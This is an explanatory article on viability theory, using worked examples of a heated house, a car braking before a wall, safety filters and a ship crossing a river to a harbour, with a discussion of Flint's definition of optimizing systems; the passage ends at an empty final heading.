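# Viability theory: goals as staying within limits rather than reaching a point

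## Reaching a target and staying within limits

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits as they change. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began it in 1976 with economies, societies and living organisms in mind, and engineers have since applied it to robots and aircraft. In every field, the basic problem starts with the ways a system can move and a set of acceptable states. The task is to find the states from which the system can stay in that set indefinitely, and what it must do to stay there.

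Viability theory offers a way to describe a goal as staying within limits. People often describe a goal as a state to reach or a score to maximize, but many ordinary goals fit neither description well. For example, someone who makes sure never to overdraw a bank account is not aiming for a particular balance and need not want the largest one.

### A house in winter

Take a house with a heater. The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, and for the house one number will do: the indoor temperature T, in degrees Celsius. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes:

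T' = −0.1(T − outside) + h

T' is the rate of temperature change in °C per hour. The first term is the leak, which cools the house each hour at a rate of one tenth of its difference from the outdoor temperature. The second term, h, is the heating, which can take any value from 0 to 3 °C per hour. It is the control, the part of the motion that an agent or regulator chooses. The occupants accept any temperature from 18 to 22 °C. This range is the constraint set K, which Aubin calls the environment.

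Suppose it is 0 °C outside. At 18 °C the house loses 1.8 °C per hour, so the heater must supply at least that much to keep the temperature in the band. At 22 °C the house loses 2.2 °C per hour, so the heater must supply no more than that. Between the two edges, any setting will do for the moment. The heater can meet both requirements, so the occupants can keep the temperature in the band in many ways. A constant 2 °C per hour works. So does a thermostat that switches the heater to full when the temperature falls to 18 °C and off when it reaches 22 °C. The house then warms for about four hours, cools for about two, and repeats this cycle without settling at one temperature.

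On a night of −15 °C, the leak at 18 °C is 3.3 °C per hour, which is more than the heater can replace. Even at full power, the heater cannot hold the house at any temperature above 15 °C. A house that starts at 22 °C drops out of the band after about eight and a half hours at full power, or just over an hour with the heater off. Heating affects how long the occupants stay comfortable, but every evolution (a course of the state over time) eventually leaves the band. The threshold is an outdoor temperature of −12 °C, at which full heating exactly offsets the leak at 18 °C.

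### Steering to 20 degrees

A heating engineer might instead aim for exactly 20 °C. With 0 °C outside, the heater could supply 2 + 0.4(20 − T). Putting this into the dynamics gives T' = −0.5(T − 20), so the gap to 20 halves about every 83 minutes. The heater can follow this formula when T is between 17.5 and 25. Below 17.5 it runs at full power and the house warms, and above 25 it stays off and the house cools, so the house approaches 20 from any starting temperature.

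In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time, 20 °C is an attractor, meaning a set of states (here only one) that the system approaches over time. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system approaches it, which here includes every temperature.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, built a general account of optimization on these two ideas. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader basin, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The definition applies to the whole physical system, without separating an agent from the thing it acts on. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer.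 Another is a team of builders with a blueprint. If someone removes some walls at night, the team rebuilds them the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a nudge puts it in a different orbit and it has no tendency to return.

The clause about perturbations follows from the rest of the definition whenever a push leaves the system inside its basin. Robustness adds a measure of how many kinds of push the system can undergo, and how large they can be, before it leaves the basin, so Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it, but a capable robot can get the ball past the barrier. Adding the robot also creates new weaknesses, because one changed bit in its code might disable it or make it send the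 ball to the highest point instead.

The engineer's formula can keep the house within its limits while missing the target. The 2 in the formula is the leak at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside. In general, the house settles at 20 °C plus a fifth of the outdoor temperature, so it settles at 21 °C when it is 5 °C outside. The controller therefore misses its target whenever the outdoor temperature is not exactly 0 °C, but it keeps the house within the band on any day between −10 and 10 °C. An engineer could remove the error by making the heater also respond to the accumulated gap, but occupants who only care about the band have no reason to want that.

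### Some evolution stays, every evolution stays

An evolution is viable in K if the state lies in K at every moment from the start onwards. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Overview and Organization*, the first chapter of their book *Viability Theory: New Directions*, define the viability kernel of K as the set of states in K from which at least one viable evolution starts. From any other state in K, every evolution leaves K in finite time. In the next chapter, *Viability and Capturability*, they pair it with the invariance kernel, the states from which all evolutions are viable:

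Viab(K) = the states x in K such that some evolution from x stays in K forever

Inv(K) = the states x in K such that every evolution from x stays in K forever

Whether one evolution within the limits is enough, or every evolution must stay within them, depends on who or what picks the evolution. If a regulator sets the heating, one is enough, because the regulator can choose it. If nobody does, there is no assurance unless every evolution stays within the limits. Aubin and his co-authors call an input that no one in the system controls a tyche, after the Greek goddess of chance, though "disturbance" is a plainer word. They have in mind uncertainty without statistical regularity, so the definition of the invariance kernel contains no probabilities. A single evolution that leaves the limits rules a state out, however unlikely that evolution is.

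For the house at 0 °C, the viability kernel is the whole band. The invariance kernel is empty, because with the heater off the temperature leaves the band within about two hours, wherever in the band it starts. If the heater could only deliver between 1.8 and 2.2 °C per hour, the invariance kernel would be the whole band, because every choice of settings would keep the temperature inside it. At −15 °C with the original heater, both kernels are empty. Aubin and colleagues call a set with an empty viability kernel a repeller. The viability kernel of this house is always either the whole band or empty. For a car in front of a wall, the state includes the car's speed, and the viability kernel covers only some of the acceptable states.

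Once the engineer fixes a rule for the heater and the weather holds steady, each starting temperature has exactly one evolution, so the two kernels coincide. They can differ again when the weather varies. If the outdoor temperature varies unpredictably between −5 and 5 °C, constant heating of 2 °C per hour is no longer safe, because in a long spell at −5 °C the house cools to 18 °C and keeps cooling. The 20-degree formula still works. At 18 °C it supplies 2.8 °C per hour against a leak of at most 2.3, and at 22 °C it supplies 1.2 against a leak of at least 1.7, so every evolution that starts in the band stays there for any weather in this range.

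### Kept, with no way back

Both kernels contain only states inside K, and their definitions don't describe what happens to a system outside it. This is the largest difference between staying within limits and Flint's kind of optimization.

One of two otherwise identical crude thermostats has a cut-out that shuts the heater down for good if the temperature ever leaves the band. As long as nothing disturbs the house, both thermostats produce the same evolutions, which are viable forever. If someone leaves a window open until the temperature drops to 16 °C and then closes it, the ordinary thermostat brings the house back to 18 °C in about an hour and a half, while the house with the cut-out cools towards 0 °C. Only the ordinary thermostat makes the house an optimizing system with the band as its target set.

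Flint discusses such a case, which he takes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, where they have far fewer possible arrangements than if they could be anywhere. Flint denies that the capped bottle is an optimizing system because its target set is no smaller than its basin. If a molecule is placed outside, nothing draws it back in. He compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, whose molecules merely stay bound together. In viability theory, though, the set of arrangements with every molecule inside the capped bottle is invariant. If staying in K were enough for having a goal, anything that physics holds together would have one.

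The convergence view is also too easy to satisfy, since a ball rolling into a hollow meets Flint's definition. The undated wiki page *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, states that no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system exists. Dovetail's researchers list both the bottle cap and the simple attractor among the difficult cases. They accept that attractors are optimizers, but consider them boring ones and agents the interesting ones.

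Something similar might rescue the limits view. From states that are in the viability kernel but not in the invariance kernel, the system can stay within the limits or leave them, depending on what the control does. At 0 °C, every state in the house's band is of this kind. The capped bottle has no such states, because nothing about it can be controlled. Having such states looks like a better mark of purposeful behaviour than staying within limits alone, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding what counts as a control. If the hand that could unscrew the cap counts, the bottle has such states too.

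Convergence puts no condition on the route. A controller that first heated the house to 28 °C and then let it settle at 20 °C would have the same attractor as the gentle one. Aubin and colleagues complain that the physical sciences' interest in attractors has led people to neglect transient evolutions, the courses a system takes before it settles, although these are everywhere in economics and biology. A system also need not ever reach its attractor. Starting from 18 °C, the house under the 20-degree controller gets steadily closer to 20 °C but never reaches it. The theory therefore has a separate notion, the capture basin, for reaching a target in finite time without breaking a limit on the way.

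The house also supports their remark that whether an equilibrium (a state that does not change) exists and whether it is viable are independent. On the night of −15 °C, with full heating, the house approaches an equilibrium of 15 °C from any starting temperature, but that equilibrium is outside the band. At 0 °C, the crude thermostat keeps the house in the band without any equilibrium.

A system can settle on a set only if it can stay in it. Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theory*, considers moving sets of constraints that guide a state towards a target as time goes to infinity. A set can serve as such a target only if it is a viability domain, meaning that from each of its states some evolution stays in it. Being able to stay in a set does not guarantee that any state outside will approach it.

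### Chance and necessity

Viability theory began as a translation of a book title. The biologist Jacques Monod had taken *Chance and Necessity* from a saying attributed, perhaps wrongly, to Democritus, and Aubin and colleagues render it as

x'(t) ∈ F(x(t)) and x(t) ∈ K

Viability theory combines chance and necessity. Chance enters through a differential inclusion. An ordinary differential equation assigns one velocity to each state, while a differential inclusion assigns a set of velocities, F(x), and leaves open which one the system takes. For the house at 20 °C with 0 °C outside, the set contains every rate from −2 to 1 °C per hour. Necessity is the requirement that the state never leave K, which Aubin described in 1991 as holding under "death penalty". Mitio Nagumo proved the first theorem of this type in 1942, for ordinary differential equations, before viability theory was developed.

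Aubin's motives came mostly from economics and the life sciences. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) argued that prediction has little meaning when no one can rerun a system's history or knows its future environment. Optimal control, the standard mathematics for finding the best way to steer a system, assumes that a decision-maker operates the controls, knows enough about the future to evaluate each course of action, and makes all decisions at the start without revising them. Aubin thought that economies and societies rarely meet these conditions. By contrast, checking whether a state satisfies a constraint requires information only about the present and, at most, the past.

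Aubin's example is a market. Each consumer is an automaton that changes its consumption at a rate depending on prices and on what it already consumes, with no utility to maximise. Prices can move so that total consumption always stays within the goods available, provided that no consumer may spend more than it earns. Aubin notes that the same assumptions also guarantee that an equilibrium exists. But the market can work without being at that equilibrium or heading for it, and this is what he and his co-authors meant when they set out to replace the "static concept of equilibrium" with the viability kernel. In 1982 he warned economists and biologists that it was still too early to apply the theory in the engineering sense, and he repeated the warning in 1991.

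A constraint set usually permits many evolutions and does not rank them, so Aubin added the inertia principle, under which a system keeps its controls constant until viability is at stake. In the crisis that follows at the edge of K, the system must find a control that turns it back or holds it there, or the limits must widen. If neither happens, the evolution "dies". When this principle is applied to the house with the smallest sufficient change of control, the heater stays off while the house cools from 22 to 18 °C, then switches to 1.8 °C per hour. The house then stays at 18 °C, where opening one window takes it out of the band. Aubin observed that a state is more robust the further it lies from the boundary, but a preference for the middle of the band would have to come from outside the constraint.

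Aubin may not have been offering a theory of goals at all. In the opening pages of his 1991 book, he set the inertia principle against the "teleological trend" of assigning aims to systems and supposing that actors steer towards them. In that account, limits take the place of purposes. Twenty years later, he and his co-authors wrote that the purpose of complex organisations is "to adapt to the environment", which makes staying within limits the purpose. The mathematics is the same either way. Part of the difference may lie in where K comes from, since the occupants of the house chose 18 to 22 °C, whereas nobody chose the range of body temperatures that a human being can survive.

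## A car in front of a wall: the safe states and the permitted actions

The heater in the house changes the temperature directly, but a driver's pedals change only the car's speed, which then changes its distance from a wall. Because of this delay, a car can be in an acceptable state and already be certain to crash.

The state of the car is a pair of numbers, its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. The dynamics are

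d' = −v

v' = u

The control u is the acceleration, which can take any value from −6 m/s² (full braking) to 5 m/s² (full throttle). The car does not reverse, and its brakes can hold it still. The constraint set K contains every state with d ≥ 0, so the car may stop right at the wall but may not run into it.

### The stopping curve

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. The driver can therefore stop in time whenever

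v² ≤ 2ad

With a = 6 m/s², a car needs 8.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, 33.3 m from 20 m/s, and 75 m from 30 m/s.

Every state that satisfies the inequality belongs to the viability kernel, because the driver can brake fully, stop, and stay stopped forever. It remains to show that no other state belongs to it. The quantity h = 2ad − v² is positive when the car has room to spare, zero on the curve where it can only just stop, and negative beyond it. Its rate of change is

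h' = 2ad' − 2vv' = −2v(a + u)

Since u is never below −a, h' is never positive. Full braking holds h constant while the car moves, and gentler braking or accelerating makes h fall. So a car that starts with a negative h keeps a negative h whatever the driver does. Because v² = 2ad − h, its speed never drops below the square root of −h, so the car reaches the wall in finite time.

A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not hit anything, so its state is in K, but h is 360 − 400 = −40. With full braking it hits the wall 2.3 seconds later at 6.3 m/s, and any other choice makes the impact faster.

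The second half of this argument is necessary, because checking only that full braking works can put the edge of the kernel in the wrong place. Turriff and Broucke give an example in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*. If the controller must pick one of two extreme settings and hold it, their system has the same curve as a car with brakes of 1 m/s². But at one state on the curve, the other setting slows the system more than three times as hard. A controller that could start with that setting and then switch would save some states beyond the curve, so the curve is not the edge of the kernel once switching is possible. The car has no such option, since no action makes h rise.

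### A test at the boundary

The argument so far followed the car all the way to the wall. The tangency condition replaces this with a check on the velocities available at each state on the boundary of a set. It relies on a precise notion of a direction that does not point out of the set. A direction w is tangent to K at the state x if a short step along w ends up outside K by at most an amount that becomes negligible compared with the step:

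lim inf (as ε → 0) of distance(x + εw, K) / ε = 0

The directions that pass form the tangent cone, T_K(x). In the interior of K every direction passes, so the condition only matters at the boundary. On a straight edge, a direction passes if it points along the edge or into the set.

Nagumo's theorem of 1942 applies to ordinary differential equations, which give each state one velocity. If the velocity varies continuously with the state and K is closed (it includes its own boundary), then every state in K has at least one evolution that stays in K if and only if the velocity at each boundary state lies in the tangent cone there. According to *On a generalization of the Nagumo–Brezis theorem* (Eftekharinasab and Horidko, 2024), Georges Bouligand had obtained some early results in 1932, and Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis each rediscovered the theorem around 1970.

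Aubin and his collaborators extended it to systems with a choice of velocities. Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, state the Viability Theorem as follows. For a closed set K, a viable evolution starts from every state in K if and only if at least one available velocity is tangent to K at each state:

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) is not empty, for every x in K

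The theorem needs some technical assumptions about F. The main one is that the set of available velocities is convex, which means that any weighted average of two available velocities is also available. The car meets these assumptions because the driver can choose any acceleration between the two extremes.

At 33.3 m and 20 m/s, a point on the car's curve, the distance shrinks at 20 m/s whatever the driver does. The driver controls only how quickly the speed changes. With full braking, h' is zero and the car moves along the curve. With braking of 5 m/s², h' is −40 and the car leaves the stopping region. Only one of the available velocities passes, but the condition requires only one. A stationary car also passes, since it can stay where it is. The stopping region therefore meets the condition everywhere.

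The original constraint set fails the test because at d = 0 with any positive speed, every available velocity points into the wall. Repeatedly deleting the states that fail does not always produce the kernel. Aubin and Frankowska show this for a system that amounts to a car between two walls. The only states that fail are those at a wall and moving into it. A car one millimetre from the wall at 20 m/s passes, because no direction of motion takes it out of the set immediately. Deleting the failing states leaves a set without part of its own edge, and putting the edge back, as the theorem requires, restores the original set.

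So the tangency condition can confirm that a proposed set is viable, but applying it to K does not produce the kernel. Aubin and colleagues characterise the kernel as the largest closed subset of K that meets the condition. Engineers can calculate it by hand for the car, but for most systems they have to approximate it by computer.

### The regulation map

The regulation map lists, for each state in the kernel, the controls whose velocity is tangent to the kernel. Written out, with D for the kernel and f(x, u) for the velocity that control u produces at state x:

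R(x) = the available controls u such that f(x, u) lies in T_D(x)

For the car it is short enough to read off.

| State of the car | Permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Moving, with room to spare (h > 0) | anything from −6 to 5 |
| Moving, on the curve (h = 0) | −6 only |
| Stopped, at any distance from the wall | 0 to 5 |
| Beyond the curve (h < 0) | none |

Every evolution that stays in the kernel uses only controls from this map. Aubin (2010), in *Une approche viabiliste du couplage des systèmes climatique et économique*, a paper on coupled climate and economic systems, therefore calls the map the mother of all viable feedbacks. A feedback is a rule that gives one control for each state, and to keep the system viable, that control must come from R(x).

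An action the map permits does not always keep the car inside the kernel. Suppose the car is stopped against the wall. The tangency test uses only the rates at which distance and speed are changing at that instant. If the car starts to accelerate, its speed is rising but its distance is not yet changing. A short step in that direction ends only negligibly outside the kernel, so the map permits acceleration. But a car that accelerated would be beyond the curve a moment later, so it has to stay still.

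The map permits every action until the car reaches the curve. At 50 m and 20 m/s, for example, the driver may even press the throttle to the floor. At full throttle the car reaches the curve after 0.43 seconds, and at constant speed after 0.83 seconds. From then on the driver has to brake fully all the way to the wall.

A driver who uses all of this freedom has no margin for error. Turriff and Broucke describe viability kernels as inherently fragile. Here, if the calculation assumed braking of 6 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 5, a car on the curve at 20 m/s hits the wall at about 8 m/s.

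### Choosing among the permitted actions

The driver needs some rule besides the limit to choose what to do in the meantime. Viability theorists have studied several selection rules, which lead to quite different drives from the same start. Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s and already braking at 4 m/s².

A slow evolution uses the smallest permitted control at each moment. The driver releases the brake, cruises for 16.7 m, and then brakes fully. The car stops at the wall after 4.2 seconds.

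A heavy evolution leaves the control unchanged for as long as possible, then changes it as slowly as viability allows. The name comes from the French *tendances lourdes*, meaning heavy trends. Here the driver keeps braking at 4 m/s², which happens to be exactly enough to stop the car at the wall after 5 seconds. If the driver had been accelerating at 1 m/s² instead, the heavy evolution would have continued that acceleration for 0.7 seconds before braking.

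Which evolution is optimal depends on the criterion. The quickest way to stop at the wall is full throttle for 0.43 seconds followed by full braking, which takes 4.1 seconds in total. The gentlest way, meaning the one with the lowest peak braking, is to brake at a constant 4 m/s². The driver could also brake fully from the start and stop 16.7 m short of the wall. The map permits all three.

Whether a rule counts as slow or heavy depends on what one treats as the control. If the control is the speed, then cruising until the curve is the heavy choice, because it leaves the speed alone. Aubin (2008), in *Ockham's razor*, takes this view for an object that moves along an interval from a to b. For each position x and speed u towards b, he asks for the smallest bound on acceleration that still keeps the object inside. The answer, which he calls the inertia function, is

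u² / (2(b − x))

For the car, this is v²/(2d), the gentlest braking that stops it before the wall. The stopping curve is the set of states where this value equals 6. To find the function, he adds the bound to the state as a third number that never changes, then computes a viability kernel for the enlarged system. This method can turn a minimisation problem into a question about staying inside a set.

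The car problem has the same structure in economics. In an example by Aubin and Frankowska, a consumer's use of a scarce good grows in proportion to its current level, a higher price slows the growth, and consumption must not exceed a ceiling. Under the inertia principle, the price stays steady until consumption reaches the ceiling, where it would have to jump to stop the growth. If the price can only change at a limited rate, it has to start rising earlier, at what they call a last-warning threshold. Suppose consumption grows at 10% a year when the price is zero, the ceiling is 100, the current price is 8, and the price can rise by at most 1 a year. By their formula, the threshold is then about 98. From there the price climbs for two years to 10, and consumption levels off at the ceiling.

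Aubin's 2010 paper applies this to the climate. Greenhouse gas concentration corresponds to the distance to the wall, the rate of pollution corresponds to the speed, and industrial activity is the control. The inertia function then measures how fast industrial activity would have to change to keep the concentration below a chosen level. Once that rate reaches the fastest change the economy can make, the change cannot slow without breaking the limit, just as the driver on the curve cannot ease off the brake. Aubin does not claim that the model is realistic. He found none of the available macroeconomic models convincing, and he used the simplest one he could write down to show the method.

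### Cycles without a clock

A selection rule can produce behaviour that looks much more purposeful than the limits behind it. In Aubin's 2008 example, almost nothing is known about a system except that its state x must stay between a and b and its acceleration must not exceed c in either direction. The usual models of biological clocks rely on differential equations with periodic solutions built in, and he wanted to show that these two constraints could produce cycles without such an equation.

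A driverless shuttle runs on a 100 m track with walls at both ends, and c is 6 m/s². It starts 33.3 m along the track, moving right at 20 m/s. It keeps that speed for 1.7 seconds, until it is 33.3 m from the right-hand wall, then decelerates at 6 m/s² and stops at the wall. If it keeps the same acceleration of −6 m/s², it moves off to the left and is back at 20 m/s after another 3.3 seconds. It then cruises left and reverses at the left-hand wall in the same way. The cycle takes 16.7 seconds. It makes a loop on a plot of velocity against position, because the shuttle's velocity is positive on the way out and negative on the way back. Aubin calls this a hysteresis cycle.

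In the heavy evolution as Aubin defines it, the shuttle reaches the right-hand wall, its acceleration switches to zero and it stays there forever. The cycle requires the further assumption that the shuttle keeps its acceleration switched on when it could stop. Aubin acknowledges this, but it qualifies his claim that viability and inertia are enough.

The claim holds up best in a limiting case. If the shuttle accelerates at 6 m/s² from the left-hand wall, it reaches 24.5 m/s at the midpoint, where it has to start braking at 6 m/s². It stops at the right-hand wall, and the same acceleration takes it back to the midpoint, where the acceleration has to reverse again. The acceleration changes only when viability requires it, every 8.2 seconds, so the inertia principle does give a cycle when applied to the acceleration, although applying it to the speed leaves the shuttle parked at a wall.

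The 2010 paper contains a more general result. Suppose a system has two constant controls, and the states where the first would take it out of K do not overlap with the states where the second would. Under suitable assumptions, a system that changes control only when it must will swing back and forth between these two sets of states. The house with the crude thermostat is an example, since it leaves its band at 18 °C with the heater off and at 22 °C with the heater on full.

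Aubin thought that similar mechanisms might explain why a cell produces a protein up to some level, lets it disappear, and starts again. He had no data for this, and he conceded in the abstract of his paper that the approach may have nothing to do with how biological clocks work.

### Do living systems optimise over time?

Aubin offered these rules as an alternative to intertemporal optimisation, which means choosing a whole course of action to get the best total score over time. In *Ockham's razor* he repeats his earlier complaints that this method needs a decision-maker, a forecast and a plan made once and for all. He adds that it needs an agreed criterion, which may not exist. He cites a letter in which Henri Poincaré told the economist Léon Walras that satisfaction is a magnitude, but not a measurable one.

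Aubin's climate paper puts more weight on the absence of a single decision-maker. Models of the climate and the economy usually have one or a few actors who pursue a well-defined objective. Aubin argues instead that many actors pull in different directions, and that together they behave like a pilot who is short-sighted, conservative and lazy but ready to seize an opportunity. The inertia principle is meant to describe this kind of pilot.

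Aubin takes his evidence from palaeontology. Peter Williamson examined more than 3,000 fossils of 13 species at Lake Turkana in Kenya. The animals stayed much the same for long stretches, interrupted by two bursts of change about two million and 700,000 years ago, apparently set off by a drop in the lake's level. In each burst, new species evolved within 5,000 to 50,000 years. Palaeontologists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and Aubin thinks the inertia principle explains it mathematically. The pattern does fit the principle, since the species stayed constant for long periods and changed when their environment became threatening. But it would also fit an account in which each species stays near the best available form until the lake changes and a different form becomes best.

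Some of his other objections are weaker than they look. An optimal policy can be a rule that gives the best action for each state rather than a plan fixed at the start, and a driver who follows such a rule adjusts to every surprise. Viability theory also needs knowledge of the future, although less of it. A driver can see at a glance that the car has not hit the wall, but to know that it must brake now, the driver has to predict what full braking will do over the next 33 m. The kernel contains this prediction for every state. Aubin could answer that organisms do not have to compute any kernel, since those that end up outside it die. That answer works well for species over many generations, but less well for a single animal that avoids a danger it has never met.

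The rules he prefers also minimise something. Slow evolutions minimise the size of the control, and heavy ones minimise how fast it changes. But they do so at each moment, without adding up a score over the future. So the dispute is mostly about whether living systems optimise over long stretches of time, and much less about whether they optimise at all.

Aubin's framework is compatible with both answers. His 2010 paper lists ways of selecting actions from the regulation map, including optimising a criterion at each state, finding the equilibrium of a game, and minimising a total over time, such as the time needed to reach a target. Someone who believes that animals optimise can accept everything about the kernel and add a score to choose between the permitted actions. Someone who rejects the score still needs another way to choose, because the regulation map alone doesn't predict what a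 driver 50 m from the wall will do.

Outside the kernel the map is empty, because no action can keep the car within the limits indefinitely. For these states, Aubin recommends what he calls persistent evolutions, which maximise the time spent within the limits. For a car 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, this means full braking, which delays the crash from 1.5 to 2.3 seconds.

### Filtering a driver's commands

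Engineers often want to leave the driver or control software in charge and intervene only to prevent a crash. A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. It passes on each safe command and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command.

The regulation map already defines a filter for the car. It passes on every command while h is positive and applies full braking when h reaches zero. This interferes as little as possible, but it is abrupt, and any delay or weakness in the brakes causes a crash. Many engineers use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere, and for which some available control at every safe state satisfies

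h' ≥ −αh

The constant α, which is positive, sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall fast. As h shrinks the permitted rate shrinks with it, and at the boundary h may not fall at all. There the rule agrees with the tangency condition. For the car, h = 2ad − v² works with any α, because full braking always gives h' = 0. Putting in h' = −2v(a + u) turns the rule into a cap on the acceleration:

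u ≤ −a + αh/(2v)

When the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, h is 200 and acceleration is capped at 5α − 6 m/s². If the driver asks for 2 m/s² of acceleration, the car brakes at 3.5 m/s² when α = 0.5 and accelerates at the requested 2 m/s² when α = 2.

| Rule | Highest acceleration allowed at 50 m and 20 m/s | Distance at which a car cruising at 20 m/s must start to brake |
|---|---|---|
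| α = 0.5 | −3.5 m/s² | 73.3 m |
| α = 2 | 4 m/s² | 43.3 m |
| Regulation map | 5 m/s² (full throttle) | 33.3 m |

All three rules protect the same set of safe states. They differ in how they treat a car that is already safe, and this difference comes from α, which neither the wall nor the brakes determine. A small α leaves more braking in reserve. If the driver cruises at 20 m/s until the filter steps in and the filter then brakes as little as it can, the braking peaks at about 4.1 m/s² with α = 0.5, so a car whose brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 still stops. With α = 2, the same drive needs nearly the full 6 m/s². But a small α also makes the approach slower. Two metres from the wall, a car with α = 0.5 can hold a speed of just under 1 m/s, while the kernel contains speeds up to 4.9 m/s. The choice of α is therefore a preference between robustness and a faster approach, within the same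 limits.

The filter also depends on a good choice of h. An engineer who skipped calculating the stopping curve might set h = d, since the distance d must not become negative. But d' = −v does not contain the acceleration, so the rule does not restrict the use of the pedals and becomes a speed limit, v ≤ αd. With α = 2, a car at 20 m/s obeys this limit until it is 10 m from the wall, and by then a crash has been unavoidable for more than a second.

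## A ship bound for a harbour: reaching a target without breaking a limit

A driver can avoid hitting a wall forever by stopping in time and staying put, but a ship in a current stronger than its engine cannot hold its position. It can stay safe only by reaching a harbour.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked how to steer a ship through a wind to a given point in the shortest time. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Avoiding Skylla and Charybdis*, added limits to the problem: cliffs, a waterfall and two obstacles named after the sea monsters of the *Odyssey*. They solved their version by computer, but a simpler river problem can be solved by hand.

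### Crossing the river

A river flows at 5 m/s, and a ship can move through the water in any direction at up to 3 m/s. The harbour is a point on one bank, 100 m above a waterfall, and the rest of that bank is cliff. The state is the ship's distance upstream of the harbour, s, and its distance from the harbour's bank, d. The ship controls its speed v and its heading θ, the angle by which it points upstream of straight across:

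s' = −5 + v sin θ

d' = −v cos θ

The constraint set K is the water above the fall, including the harbour. A ship that points straight at the bank drifts 5 m for every 3 m it crosses. Pointing upstream reduces the drift but also slows the crossing. At full speed, the drift per metre crossed is

(5 − 3 sin θ) / (3 cos θ)

The drift per metre crossed is smallest when sin θ = 3/5, a heading about 37° upstream of straight across. The ship then crosses at 2.4 m/s and drifts downstream at 3.2 m/s, so it drifts 4/3 m for each metre it crosses. From 60 m out, it must start at least 80 m upstream of the harbour, and from exactly 80 m it arrives after 25 seconds. If it starts 79 m upstream, it meets the cliff 1 m downstream of the harbour.

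The average of available velocities is also available, so a ship that can reach the harbour by a curved course can also get there in a straight line, in the same time, by holding its average velocity. The ship can therefore reach the harbour only from starting states with s ≥ (4/3)d, and from all of them. These states form a cone with its tip at the harbour.

Mathematicians who study Zermelo's problem often assume that the current is weak. *A non-parametric Zermelo navigation equation for strictly convex control sets* (Della Rossa, Freddi and Pinatto, 2025) makes this assumption to prove that solutions exist. In a strong current, many starting points have no route to the harbour.

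Even with its bow straight upstream, the ship drifts downstream at 2 m/s. It goes over the waterfall or hits a cliff within (s + 100)/2 seconds. No evolution stays in K forever, so the viability kernel is empty, although the cone is not.

### Capture basins

Aubin and colleagues call a set like this cone the capture basin of the target C in K:

Capt(K, C) = the states x in K such that some evolution from x reaches C at a finite time T and stays in K from time 0 to T

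If every evolution must reach the target, rather than at least one, the resulting set is the absorption basin. For this river it contains only the harbour itself, since a ship anywhere else can be steered to miss it.

Capture requires arrival in finite time. Under the 20-degree controller, a house at 18 °C approaches 20 °C but never reaches it, so 18 °C is in the basin of attraction of 20 °C but not in its capture basin. If the heater may run at full power, the house reaches 20 °C in under two hours when it is 0 °C outside, so 18 °C is in both basins. Capture also doesn't require the system to settle at the target. A ship can reach the harbour, but the harbour is not an attractor, because the current would carry an unmoored ship past it.

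The capture basin is closely related to the viability kernel. Aubin and colleagues define a viability kernel with a target as the states from which some evolution stays in K either forever or until it reaches C. If no evolution can stay in K forever without reaching C, this kernel equals the capture basin. The river is such a case, because the current eventually carries a ship into the cliffs or over the waterfall unless it reaches the harbour.

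### Growing the basin outward

One can build the cone by working backwards from the harbour. A ship that starts 5t metres directly upstream and only drifts arrives after t seconds. In that time, the engine can move it up to 3t metres in any direction relative to the water. So the starting points from which it can arrive after exactly t seconds form a disc of radius 3t metres centred 5t metres upstream, minus any part on land. The disc's radius is 30 m for t = 10 and 60 m for t = 20. Together, the discs for all values of t fill the cone.

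Obstacles and varying currents rule out such a formula, but the same procedure works in small steps. It starts with the target, adds every acceptable state from which some control leads into the set built so far in one step without leaving K, and repeats until nothing new qualifies. Suppose a barge 30 m wide lies across the current, well inside the cone. A ship heading for its middle must move 15 m sideways to clear it and drifts at least 20 m while doing so. The barge therefore excludes a triangle of open water reaching 20 m upstream. The procedure never adds these states, because every step from them leads to another state in the triangle or into the barge.

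*Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems*, a later chapter of the same book, gives a test for the finished set. The capture basin is the only set D between C and K that passes two conditions:

- From every state in D, the system can reach C without leaving D.
- From no state of K outside D can the system reach D without leaving K.

The harbour by itself satisfies only the first condition, and the whole river satisfies only the second. The cone minus the triangle behind the barge is the only set that satisfies both.

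On a computer, each step covers a grid of cells, and rounding can put a cell on the wrong side of the basin's edge. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis*, avoid this error by calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. For a box of starting states, their method computes another box that is certain to contain every state the system could be in at a given time. If a control takes the entire starting box into states already proved to be in the basin, without leaving K, the algorithm adds the box to the basin. If no control can take any of the box to the target or to states not yet rejected, the algorithm rejects it. At every stage, the true basin lies between an inner set of added boxes and an outer set of all boxes not yet rejected, and the boxes between the two sets remain undecided.

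They tested it on a car whose engine was too weak for the hills it had to climb. In the best-known version of this problem, the car can climb a hill only by first backing up the opposite slope to gain speed. Because the car has to move away from its target first, a controller that always reduced the distance would fail.

### A sea with a waterfall

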